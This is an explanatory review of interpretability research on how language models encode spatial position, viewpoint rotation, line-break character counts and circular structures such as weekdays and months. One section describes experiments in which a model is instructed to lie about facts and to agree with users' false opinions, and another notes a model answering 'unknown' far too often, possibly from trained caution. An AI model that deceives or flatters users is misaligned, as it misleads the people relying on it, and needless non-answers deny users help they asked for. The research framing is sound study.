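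The success rate was 55% with those 286 units set to zero and 62% with the position units set to zero, compared with 59% for the intact model. The intact model had scored 66% in the earlier run, so differences of this size are noise. When Martorell set to zero every unit that correlated with correct moves in the JSON format, about 60% of the total, the model stopped giving coherent answers.

The grid was decodable, but nothing showed that it drove the moves. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because other units may carry the same information, as in Jiang's example of a value stored twice.

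### A map assembled from local descriptions

*Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* describes an experiment with an invented city, 100 kilometres across with 1,024 named places. Researchers retrained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on statements of the distance and compass bearing from one place to another, without giving it coordinates. After training on 80% of the pairs, the model predicted distances and bearings for the remaining pairs with average errors below 1%.

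They then tried to decode each place's coordinates from the activation for its name, mainly with a small neural network. Next, they trained the model on shortest routes through the city and decoded its current location after each step of a route. The table gives the average distance between decoded and true locations.

| Location decoded | Neural network probe, before retraining | Neural network probe, after | Linear probe, after |
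|---|---|---|---|
| A named place | 39.2 km | 1.2 km | 5.0 km |
| The current point on a route | 30.4 km | 3.0 km | 18.7 km |

For named places, the choice of probe matters little, since the linear probe also recovers most of the map, though less precisely. For routes, the claim depends heavily on the neural network probe. The model may store its current location in a curved form that a linear probe can't read. Or the activations may contain the starting point and the moves so far, and the probe may compute the location from them. The comparison with the original model doesn't rule out this second possibility, because that model had no information about where the places were.

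A linear probe also did poorly at predicting the distance between two places from their activations, with an R² of 0.20 compared with 1.00 for the neural network. Calculating a distance involves squaring differences between coordinates, which a linear formula can't do, so the linear probe's poor result isn't evidence against a map.

Retraining also limits the claim. The researchers report that the model lost its general language abilities in the process. The result shows that a transformer can assemble a map from relative statements when its training consists of little else, but it does not show that an ordinary language model does this with the few spatial remarks in a novel or a travel guide. The map is also in the model's weights, which makes it closer to knowledge of real places than to a scene worked out from a prompt.

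Another version of the model, which the researchers trained only on questions and answers about pairs of places, casts doubt on whether the decodable map produces the answers. Its distance predictions were even more accurate, with an average error of 0.003% compared with 0.11%, but the probe's error for named places rose from 1.2 to 23.1 km. The researchers explain that this training never required the model to predict a place's name, so it put less pressure on the model to organise the activations for names. The information might be somewhere they didn't probe. In any case, the model answered accurately without an easily decodable map at that point in the network.

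The researchers altered the model's routes but did not edit the map inside it. When they replaced one road in a route with another, the model's next choice of road was valid only 12% of the time. The model often couldn't continue sensibly from an unexpected location, regardless of what the probe found on ordinary routes.

A model can also learn a new layout without retraining. In *ICLR* (2025), researchers arranged ordinary words on a hidden grid, moved at random between neighbouring words and gave a model only the resulting sequence. As the sequence gets longer, the model's activations for the words can come to mirror the grid. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tests whether models can then use the layout to give a valid next word, either immediately or after several intervening tokens, and reports that they have difficulty.

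### Position in a line of text

The most detailed account of how a language model represents position is about line breaks. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, so a model that predicts such text must also predict where the lines break, even though its tokens don't indicate how many characters they contain. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

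In one example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", the line grows to 46 characters and the word fits. If it is "aluminum", the line would grow to 51, so the model should start a new line. The model makes this decision in four steps.

**Counting the characters.** Each token's embedding contains information about its length. Attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention component, add up these lengths in the first two layers. A head uses the last line break as a reference point, attending mainly to it for the first few tokens of a line and then spreading its attention over recent tokens. It roughly estimates the character count by multiplying the number of tokens by an average length of about four characters, then correcting for unusually long or short tokens. The heads cover different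 parts of the line, and the sum of their outputs is much more accurate than any single head's output.

A linear probe predicts the resulting count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model stores the count along a twisting curve rather than a straight line. The curve, formed by the average activations for counts from 1 to 150, lies almost entirely within six dimensions.

**Estimating the line width.** At each line break, the model stores the length of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one estimate of the maximum width.

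**Comparing the count with the width.** How much an attention head reads from an earlier token depends on a matching score, which is the dot product of transformed versions of the two tokens' activations. A simplified example shows why a curve is useful. Suppose a count of *i* characters lies at an angle of *i* degrees on a circle, and a line width of *k* lies at *k* degrees. The matching score is then cos(*i* − *k*), which is highest when the count equals the width. If the head first rotates the counts by 5 degrees, the score becomes cos(*i* + 5 − *k*), which peaks five characters before the end of the line. If both numbers were on a straight line, the score would be *i* × *k*, which would keep growing with the count whatever the width.

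On a plain circle the peak would be very blunt, since a count that is off by 10 would still score cos(10°), or about 0.98. The extra bends in the model's curve separate neighbouring counts more sharply.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that do this kind of twisting, and called them boundary heads. As the line fills up, a boundary head attends more strongly to the previous line break. The response of a single head is ambiguous. For example, one head responds almost identically to 5 and to 17 remaining characters. Several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of the space left.

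Late in the network, the model determines whether the next word fits on the line by combining its estimate of the remaining space with the length of the word it is about to predict. These two quantities lie in nearly perpendicular parts of the activation, so a straight boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't, as on a graph with remaining space on one axis and word length on the other. In the example, 8 characters remain and " aluminum" needs 9, including the space. On real text, a simple classifier based on this geometry scored a randomly chosen line break higher than a randomly chosen other position 91% of the time.

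The researchers tested the account by changing the activations. Deleting the dimensions that hold the character count made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on its predictions of other tokens. They also deleted random dimensions for comparison. In another test, they left the text unchanged and replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts. Editing only the six dimensions of the curve changed whether the model predicted a line break. Edits to the estimate of remaining space had a similar effect.

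Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark a position in listings of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example, without changing the length of the line, drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of 180 other two-character insertions had only moderate effects. Insertions that drew away more attention also tended to lower the probability of predicting a line break more. Inserting "@@" also led the model to answer incorrectly when the researchers asked it which of two lines was shorter.

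### Use and decodability compared

The experiments differ most in what the researchers changed and how specific a change in output they could predict.

| Position | Change inside the model | Effect on the output | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object in a sentence | Added a relation's direction | Intended relation named in 74% of trials | For the relation word, but not for a layout |
| Objects in a layout (polar probe) | Added or subtracted a relation's direction | Correct object became more or less likely | Moderate for direction, none for distance |
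| Agent on a grid | Silenced units shared by all formats | No clear change | None |
| Places in an invented city | None | – | None |
| Character in a line | Replaced the character count | Prediction of a line break changed | Strong |

The line-break result is stronger evidence than the steering of "left" and "above". In any test of this kind, an edit that produces the word it was aimed at, such as "left", may have acted on the word alone. To place a line break, the model has to compare the character count with the width of the line and the length of the next word, so an edit to the count that changes the line break shows that later steps use the count as input.

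Line breaks are also an unusually favourable case because they are common in training data, the model predicts them well, and the position has only one dimension. A drawing made of characters needs at least two, a row and a column. Gurnee and colleagues found that activations for row and column numbers in tables lie on similar curves, but they reported no interventions on those activations.

*The Missing Root* (2026) describes a more direct way to get a model to use a spatial layout. The researchers adapted Qwen3-1.7B to build a workspace of object tokens from a description, move the objects as instructed and answer spatial questions from the result, without describing the scene in words along the way. Because the answers depend on the workspace by design, the work shows what a small model can learn to do, but not how an unmodified model handles the same description.

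## Direction, orientation and change of viewpoint

The objects described so far have stayed in place relative to each other, and the descriptions have had no particular viewpoint. When an observer turns, three kinds of information become easy to confuse. In this section, a *direction* is a turn stated in the text, such as "left by 90 degrees". An *orientation* is the way the observer faces after the turn, such as west. The *view* is whatever lies ahead at that orientation.

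In the following puzzle, an observer stands in a room and turns four times. The text gives the turns and the first four views, but not the orientations. North is just a convenient label for the starting orientation.

| Turn stated in the text | Orientation afterwards | View |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | north | plate |
| left by 90 degrees | west | faucet |
| right by 180 degrees | east | wardrobe |
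| left by 360 degrees | east | wardrobe |
| left by 90 degrees | north | ? |

The correct answer is the plate, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "unknown". The first and last turns have the same wording, but the first ends facing west and the last ends facing north. A model can copy "left" and "90" from the prompt, but it must compute the orientation by adding up the turns. If right turns count as positive, the sum is −90 + 180 − 360 − 90 = −360, a full circle. The model then has to identify which object was in that direction.

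### Turning in a described room

The puzzle is one of 19,591 in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026). Each puzzle has two to five turns of 0, 90, 180, 270 or 360 degrees. If the last turn leaves the observer facing a direction they have not faced before, the correct answer is "unknown".

The researchers tested eight text-only models and seven vision-language models, which can also receive images through a separate encoder, but gave all of them only text. The table shows accuracy (%) for models that have both a text-only and a vision-language version. It lists accuracy for immediate answers first, then accuracy after written reasoning for models that have a reasoning mode.

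| Model | Text-only | Vision-language | Text-only, reasoning | Vision-language, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.9 | 48.7 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.8 | 59.8 | – | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 33.7 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.0 | 59.2 | 52.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 53.1 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 96.6 |

Twenty master's students made no errors on a sample of 10,000 puzzles, but people aren't always this reliable. In one item from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), Mark faces south, Ali faces east, and Mark turns 90 degrees to his right. Only 48% of people could correctly say whether the two then faced the same way, and Gemma-3-27B also got it wrong.

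A model could score about 75% on these puzzles without tracking its orientation. Two of the five angles, 0 and 360 degrees, leave the view unchanged. If all five are equally likely, repeating the last object after those turns gives the right answer in 40% of puzzles, and answering "unknown" after every other turn is right in about another 35%. This shortcut would score 88% on puzzles with two turns and 65% on those with five. Qwen2.5 32B, the best text-only model, scored 89% and 62%, which doesn't show whether it used the shortcut or a better method. Among models that answered immediately, only Gemini 3 Flash reached the shortcut's overall score, with 75.9%.

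Yang, Jian and colleagues conclude that training on images improves spatial ability even when the prompt contains no images. The vision-language model did better in four of the five pairs, but Qwen2.5 32B is a large exception. The paired models may also differ in other ways, such as how readily they answer "unknown".

### What the probes found

Linear probes were fitted to the activation at the end of each line that stated a turn, in six models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They identified the direction and angle of the turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, as expected, since the line contains both.

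Orientation relative to the start was much harder to decode. Accuracy was low in every layer of every model, though higher in the vision-language models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight.

Neural network probes scored higher, but they may have added up some of the turns themselves. Also, whenever the first object reappears in a prompt, the observer must be facing the starting direction again, so some of the decodable orientation may come from matching object names.

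In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, An, Yang and colleagues (2026) used prompts without this clue. One gives a starting direction of north and the instructions "Turn right. Turn left. Turn around. Turn right", so the final direction is west. Qwen2.5-7B chose the correct compass direction from four options about as often as chance, 23% to 28% of the time depending on the version and language. Linear probes for the final orientation had an R² of about zero even at the best layer, while those for the relative position of objects reached 0.38.

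An and colleagues also report that deleting the features most relevant to orientation reduced accuracy by 29%, which is hard to reconcile with their other results. Accuracy was never above 28%, so the drop can't be in percentage points, and a relative drop of 29% would take a model from roughly chance to below chance.

### From orientation to answer

To find which parts of the model determine the answer, Yang, Jian and colleagues ran each puzzle twice, once as written and once with the last turn reversed, so that "left" became "right". They copied the output of one attention head from the second run into the first and kept the other heads fixed. Then they measured how far the model's scores moved from the original answer towards the answer to the reversed puzzle.

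Only a few heads had much effect, mostly in the last eight layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Deleting the most influential heads reduced accuracy sharply, while deleting random ones made little difference. Heads in the early layers showed almost no effect, but this method would miss most of their influence, because an early head normally affects the answer through later heads, and the researchers held those constant.

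They then examined which words the influential heads attended to:

- One head in layer 22 attended to all the possible answers, including "unknown".
- Heads in layers 23 and 26 attended mainly to the answer the model went on to give.
- A head in layer 27 attended strongly to "unknown", even when the earlier heads had settled on an object.

The head in layer 27 seems to respond to the meaning of "unknown". When the instructions told the model to write "sad" in undecidable cases, the head did not attend to "sad", but it attended to the Chinese translation of "unknown". Deleting the head cut the share of "unknown" answers from 66% to 41%. The correct share is about 35% if all angles are equally likely, so the intact model gave this answer far too often. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that safety training taught the model to be cautious.

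In their account, early layers collect the stated turns, middle layers work out the orientation, and late heads choose an answer. They attribute the failure to the late heads not connecting the orientation with the object seen there. This may be right, but the probes could not reliably decode the orientation, so many errors may arise earlier. Two tests that the study does not report could help show where the errors arise. One would measure how often the model still names the wrong object when the probe decodes the correct orientation. The other would change the orientation represented inside the model and check whether the answer changes to the matching object.

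An experiment of the second kind succeeded on the transformer trained on taxi rides. Beckmann and colleagues decoded the bearing from the taxi to its destination, which the model represents on a circle, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they set this bearing to a chosen value, the taxi followed it for the next 12 moves with the same median error. The model clearly uses a compass direction, although it is the direction to the destination rather than the direction the taxi faces.

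Yang, Jian and colleagues also trained only the 32 most influential heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on new puzzles of the same kind, which raised accuracy from 48.7% to 78.7%. Training the whole model raised accuracy to 96.3% but lowered the score on a test of general reasoning from 49% to 36%. Training only the heads barely changed the general reasoning score. The rise to 78.7% supports their account less than it appears to, because the shortcut would score only slightly lower. The heads may mostly have learned when to answer "unknown". Training them also raised the model's score on the viewpoint questions of *SpinBench*, a test with images, from 44.8% to 48.4%.

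### Left and right from across a table

A question about someone else can also change the viewpoint. People can easily judge whether an object is in front of another person by following that person's line of sight. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) explains that judging the person's left and right takes more effort, because people must set aside their own view and mentally rotate the scene.

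Vision-language models often fail to take another viewpoint. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that they overwhelmingly answered from the camera's viewpoint. In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-13B with pictures of a figure at various angles. The model scored 100% when the figure's left and right matched the viewer's and 0% when they were reversed. Yet many of the model's units varied smoothly with the figure's angle, so it had information about orientation that it didn't use in its answers.

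In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied a text-only version. Alice and Bob sit facing each other across a table, with a plant on Alice's left. The model has to say whether the plant is on the left or the right from either Alice's or Bob's point of view. It can copy the answer for Alice from the prompt, but it has to reverse it for Bob.

At each layer, the researchers subtracted the average activation for objects on Alice's right from the average for objects on her left to get a left–right direction for the questions about Alice. They computed one for the questions about Bob in the same way, then compared the two using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

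In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were closely aligned in early layers and largely opposed in later ones. The researchers call this change across layers *rotation*. They measure it as the largest drop in cosine similarity from a layer in the first half of the network to one in the second half, which can be at most 2. The drop averaged 1.40 over 20 versions of the system prompt.

### Why this is not mental rotation

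The rotation in this study occurs in the model's activation space, where the encoding of "left" and "right" changes from one layer to the next. It need not correspond to any movement of the table or the people around it.

An invented example with two numbers shows how little it might involve. Suppose the first number stores the side stated in the text and never changes, while the second stores the answer the model is preparing to give. At the start, the second number is the same for every prompt. It then grows by *t* in favour of the answer "left" or "right". Since the answers about Bob are reversed, the left–right directions are

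Alice: (1, *t*)  Bob: (1, −*t*)

and their cosine similarity is (1 − *t*²)/(1 + *t*²). This is 1 when *t* = 0, falls to 0 when *t* = 1 and reaches −0.6 when *t* = 2. The directions appear to swing apart by more than 90 degrees, although the model has only become more confident about which word to say.

Alice and Bob always face each other, so a model can answer every question about Bob by giving the opposite word. The real model may do something more elaborate, but the task doesn't require it. The researchers found the same pattern, with an average drop of 1.45, when they instructed the model to lie about facts, a task with no scene to rotate. They take the similarity as a sign of a general mechanism for transforming representations, and such a mechanism could simply reverse the answer.

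Psychologists speak of mental rotation in people because of how long people take to decide whether two pictures show the same object. As *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) describes, response time increases in proportion to the angle between the views, which suggests that people mentally turn the object through the angles in between. A comparable test for a language model would seat Bob at several angles to Alice, so that saying the opposite word would no longer work, and look for intermediate orientations in the activations.

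The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. It was still 0.88 when the researchers compared facts the model got right with facts it got wrong, where they expected no rotation. They caution that cosine similarity means less in this comparison because a single direction describes those activations poorly. When they told the model to agree with the user's false opinions, the drop was 1.16, not significantly larger than with shuffled labels.

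The researchers altered activations only in the lying task. When they copied the outputs of a few attention heads from lying runs into honest ones, the answers changed and rotation appeared at the same time. They conclude that the rotation and the changed answers have a common cause, not that rotation produces the answers. For left and right, the evidence shows only that the change across layers accompanies the change in perspective.

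### Larger models

Neither study examined the internals of a model with more than 8 billion weights, and both analysed answers given without prior reasoning. The viewpoint study also tested the behaviour of larger models. When Qwen3-VL-32B reasoned before answering, it scored 98% on puzzles with two turns and 96% on those with five, far above what the shortcut would score.

Reasoning also changes what the model has to represent, because the model can write down its orientation and later copy it from the text, just as it copies a stated turn. In one published example, Qwen3-VL-8B set the starting direction to 0 degrees, added 180 for a right turn and subtracted 180 for a left one. High accuracy after reasoning therefore doesn't show that a model can track its orientation without writing it down.

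Reasoning also helps with imagined shapes. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) asked models and people to combine and rotate letters described in words. For example, a D turned on its side with a J attached below looks like an umbrella. GPT-5 scored 3.35 out of 5 with the most reasoning and 2.04 with the least, while people scored 2.85. McCarty and Morales leave open whether models use something like a picture or only descriptions.

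Even large models that reason may lose track of orientation over a long series of turns. Each quarter turn moves the orientation one step left or right through a cycle of four directions, so the new orientation depends on the previous one. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models on similar updates and found that accuracy fell substantially as the sequences got longer. The same models did well when each update replaced the old value, as "now face west" would.

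It is also possible that larger models never store an orientation after each turn. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that CodeLlama-13B did not process successive changes to described objects one by one across its layers. If a model combines the turns only when it has to answer, a probe at the end of each turn would fail to decode an orientation, even if the model always answers correctly.

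## How symmetry in word statistics shapes activations

Weekdays and months repeat in a cycle, as compass directions do for an observer who keeps turning right. Language models arrange their activations for weekdays and months in circles, and researchers can now derive these circles from the statistics of ordinary text.

### Circles of weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for concepts that take more than one direction to represent. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list, and grouped similar directions together. In one group, the seven days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. The twelve months did the same in another.

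They then asked models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered only 8 and 10 correctly, about as many as expected from guessing, although its activations also arrange weekdays and months in circles.

To test whether the two larger models use the circle to identify the day, Engels and colleagues fitted a circular probe, which predicts a point on a circle instead of a single number. In a question asking which day is two days after Monday, for example, they moved the activation for "Monday" to Thursday's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all questions. The model's output then shifted from Wednesday towards Saturday, the right answer for Thursday. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing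 the whole activation. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

The circular plane is therefore enough for the model to identify the day in the question, but this doesn't explain how the model adds two days. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds ordinary numbers instead of moving around the circle. To work out which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February.

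Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from one prompt into another. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying from a question about months into a sum made it output the expected total, sometimes with an extra 100, in over 60% of cases. The model gave different numbers for totals of 3 and 15, which both mean March, so it was not only moving around a twelve-month circle. The circle for the answer became readable at the end of the question only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had computed the total in layer 18. They studied one model and only questions that count forwards, so other models may work differently.

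It is also unclear whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggests that the circle represents continuous time. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, found a similar circle in Llama-3.1-8B's output probabilities, where moving along the circle shifts probability from one day to the next.

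Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue against the continuous reading. Clock times moved an activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Steering the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change in a direction outside the circle shifted it by one to two hours. When they steered in an early layer, the output changed in steps, with little change near each weekday and rapid change in between. It changed more smoothly only when they steered close to the output. In this model, the weekdays seem to be seven separate states arranged in a circle, with no times of day represented between them.

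### Counting which words appear together

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the calendar arithmetic, so the arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason for them. Karkada and colleagues trace them to co-occurrence statistics. For two words *i* and *j*, they compare the probability *P*ᵢⱼ of finding the words near each other with the probability expected by chance, *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ:

*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)

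The value is 0 if the words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 if they do so three times as often. It lies between −2 and 2.

For a pair of months, this value depends almost entirely on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues explain this with a simple model of seasonal text. Each seasonal word has a peak time of year, and the closer a passage's season is to that peak, the more likely the passage is to contain the word. If this likelihood rises and falls in the same way around every word's peak, the value for two words depends only on the distance between their peaks. February and April then have the same value as September and November.

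In a table of these values for all twelve months, each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. A table with this pattern is a *circulant matrix*.

Word2vec, an early method for learning word embeddings, finds vectors whose dot products approximately match the values of *M*. One can construct such vectors from the table's *eigenvectors*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, and multiplying the table by it gives the same list scaled by a constant, the *eigenvalue*. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every word, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. An embedding with few dimensions keeps only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

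### Four words on a compass

A table for "north", "east", "south" and "west" is small enough to work through by hand. In an example with invented numbers, each word has a value of 1 with itself, 0.2 with each of its two neighbours and −0.4 with its opposite.

| | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| East | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.4 |
| South | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
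| West | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The list (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts north with south, is an eigenvector. Multiplying it by the first row gives 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and by the second gives 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The other two rows give −1.4 and 0, so the result is the same list multiplied by 1.4.

The list (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts east with west, also has an eigenvalue of 1.4. A third list, (1, −1, 1, −1), contrasts north and south with east and west, and has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. The remaining eigenvector gives all four words the same number, and centring the vectors, by subtracting their average, removes it.

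The two largest eigenvalues give north the coordinates (0.84, 0), east (0, 0.84), south (−0.84, 0) and west (0, −0.84). The four words lie on a circle in compass order, although the table contains no angles or coordinates.

Now suppose writers often mention opposites together, as in "from north to south", so that the value for opposites is 0.6 instead of −0.4. The table has the same symmetry and eigenvectors as before, but its eigenvalues change.

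| Contrast | Opposites at −0.4 | Opposites at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| North against south | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| East against west | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| North and south against east and west | 0.2 | 1.2 |

The main axis now groups north with south and east with west. A one-dimensional embedding would give north and south the same position. Symmetry therefore determines the possible patterns, but the values in the table determine which dominate. With four words, the circle dominates whenever neighbours have a higher value than opposites.

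### From the compass to the calendar

The same reasoning works for twelve months. Place each month at an angle *θ*, with 30° between neighbours, and consider the wave cos(*kθ*), which rises and falls *k* times a year. Let *C*(*d*) be the co-occurrence value for months *d* steps apart. In the row for a given month, the month *d* steps later and the month *d* steps earlier both have this value, so together they contribute

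*C*(*d*) [cos(*k*(*θ* + 30°*d*)) + cos(*k*(*θ* − 30°*d*))] = 2*C*(*d*) cos(30°*kd*) × cos(*kθ*)

This is a constant times cos(*kθ*), the height of the wave at the month itself. The month's own entry and the entry for the month six steps away also contribute multiples of cos(*kθ*). Adding everything up returns the original wave multiplied by

*λ*ₖ = *C*(0) + 2*C*(1) cos(30°*k*) + … + 2*C*(5) cos(150°*k*) + *C*(6) cos(180°*k*)

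The wave is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue *λ*ₖ. The calculation for sin(*kθ*) gives the same eigenvalue, so for most values of *k* the waves come in pairs of equal size. The pair that completes one cycle a year places each month at (*r* cos *θ*, *r* sin *θ*), a point on a circle of radius *r*.

This pair dominates because months further apart appear together less often. Karkada and colleagues found that the decline is close to exponential, and an exponential decline always gives slower waves larger eigenvalues. The next pair completes two cycles a year, which bends the circle up and down twice in a third dimension and gives it a saddle shape. Similar mathematics applies to historical years, but they form an open curve because 2020 doesn't lead back to 1700.

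### Tests in real text

Karkada and colleagues counted word co-occurrences in about 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000. The months lay on a circle close to the predicted one in embeddings built from these counts. They also did in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, for sentences such as "The month of the year is April".

The exceptions also fit the explanation. "May" is a common verb as well as a month, and its word embedding is out of line with those of the other months. Gemma's representation of "May" is out of place when the prompt is only the month's name, but it moves towards its position on the circle when a sentence makes clear that the word means the month. The curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, which are the subject of unusually many Wikipedia articles.

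These comparisons rely mostly on plots. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match on a smaller sample of Wikipedia. The interval between two months accounted for 87% of the variation in their co-occurrence values. The average cosine similarity between the months' predicted and actual positions was 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels.

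The circle forms even without data on how often months appear together. Karkada and colleagues set the value for every pair of months to 0, as if months co-occurred only by chance, and left the rest of the table unchanged. With 1,000 dimensions, the embeddings still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products came close to the deleted values.

The missing information came from other words. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so words like these also indicate when each month occurs. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect is robust because the eigenvalues of the seasonal waves grow with the number of seasonal words. Only 144 entries are for pairs of months, so changing those entries has little effect in a large vocabulary.

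The circle of months depends on compression. If embeddings had as many dimensions as there are words, they could reproduce the deleted entries exactly, and the months would no longer form a circle. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in autoencoders trained to compress a list of the words in a passage and then reconstruct it. With 10,000 words compressed into 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" on December's side. This arrangement is efficient because the presence of "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

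In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues used twelve artificial features correlated like months. Networks with very few dimensions arranged them in a circle, but networks with six to ten dimensions placed them in opposite pairs. With twelve dimensions, each feature had its own direction and the circle disappeared. The same symmetrical statistics can therefore lead to different arrangements, depending on how many dimensions the network has and its training objective.

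### Latitude and longitude

The account also applies to the geographic probes, because the names of places co-occur less often the farther apart the places are, much as the names of months do. The leading eigenvectors are therefore broad waves across the map, such as one that is high in the east and low in the west.

A linear probe can add such waves together to approximate latitude, which increases steadily from south to north. The slow waves give a rough version, and the faster ones correct the details. Karkada and colleagues prove a limit on the squared error for places spaced evenly on a grid. Each halving of this limit requires the probe to use about four times as many components on a two-dimensional map, and about twice as many on a timeline. In a test on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, the error fell at about the predicted rate.

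The proof assumes that places lie on an even grid and that the map wraps around at the edges. Real places meet neither condition, so Karkada and colleagues calculated the waves for the 48 contiguous US states numerically, using a model in which co-occurrence depended only on distance. Similar waves appeared in word embeddings, a text embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, although the agreement was only qualitative. The researchers left out Gemma's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others.

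The derivation therefore strengthens the objection that word associations could explain the success of geographic probes, though it doesn't rule out a richer map.

### Musical chords

Storan and colleagues extend the theory to any *group*, a set of relabellings that can be combined and undone. Shifting every month forward by some number of places is one example. Every group has its own basic patterns, which for months are the waves described above. They prove that if a group leaves a family's co-occurrence statistics unchanged and can turn any word in the family into any other, the embeddings consist of that group's basic patterns. The text then determines only how large each pattern is.

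One test of this used the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every note of a chord up by the same amount. Inversion turns the chord's intervals upside down, so that a major chord becomes a minor one. Transpositions and inversions together give 24 changes, which combine like the rotations and reflections of a regular twelve-sided polygon.

Bach's chords follow this symmetry approximately, since averaging the co-occurrence values over all 24 changes kept 82% of their variation. In the strongest plane of the embeddings, the major chords form one circle and the minor chords another. Neighbouring chords on each are a fifth apart, like C and G, as in the traditional circle of fifths. The chords' predicted and actual positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.98 in this plane, and 0.94 and 0.80 in the next two. These figures are weaker evidence than if the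 predictions had been made without looking at the data, because the researchers took the size of the circles and the angle between them from the same chorales.

ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on sequences of chords, had the same structure in its activations, with a similarity of 0.91.

### Two readings of the night sky

*Sky sphere representation in language models*, published in July 2026, covers seven open models with 32 to 235 billion weights. The researchers gave them unfinished sentences such as "stargazers spot X right beside", with X replaced by one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. They predicted each object's position on a sphere using linear probes fitted to the other objects. In six of the models, the best R² was between 0.65 and 0.85 and the median error was 12° to 21°.

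They described the models' representation of the sky as a sphere rather than a flat chart. A flat chart has to be cut somewhere, so two neighbouring stars can end up at opposite edges, and they found no sign of a coordinate that jumps in this way. The spherical representation was weaker and less prominent on more general prompts about the same objects.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations and concluded that the representation is more than a sphere. If the similarity of two objects depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the theory predicts a series of patterns called *spherical harmonics*. The first set contains three patterns, which are the ordinary coordinates of a point on a sphere. The second set contains five, which vary more quickly across the sky, and later sets vary faster still. In Mistral Large 2, the first four principal components mostly matched the first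 set. The match was imperfect partly because one of them also separated stars from constellations. The next four components matched the second set, and later ones matched the third. Five of the seven models had this order.

The two readings differ less than they appear to. The months lie on a circle in two dimensions and on a saddle-shaped loop in three, and both descriptions are correct. Likewise, the sky objects lie on a sphere in the first three dimensions, and the later harmonics bend that sphere into further dimensions. In both readings, an object's position in the activations depends on its position in the sky. However, the symmetry is quite approximate, since the angle between two objects explained only about half the variation in how similar their activations were.

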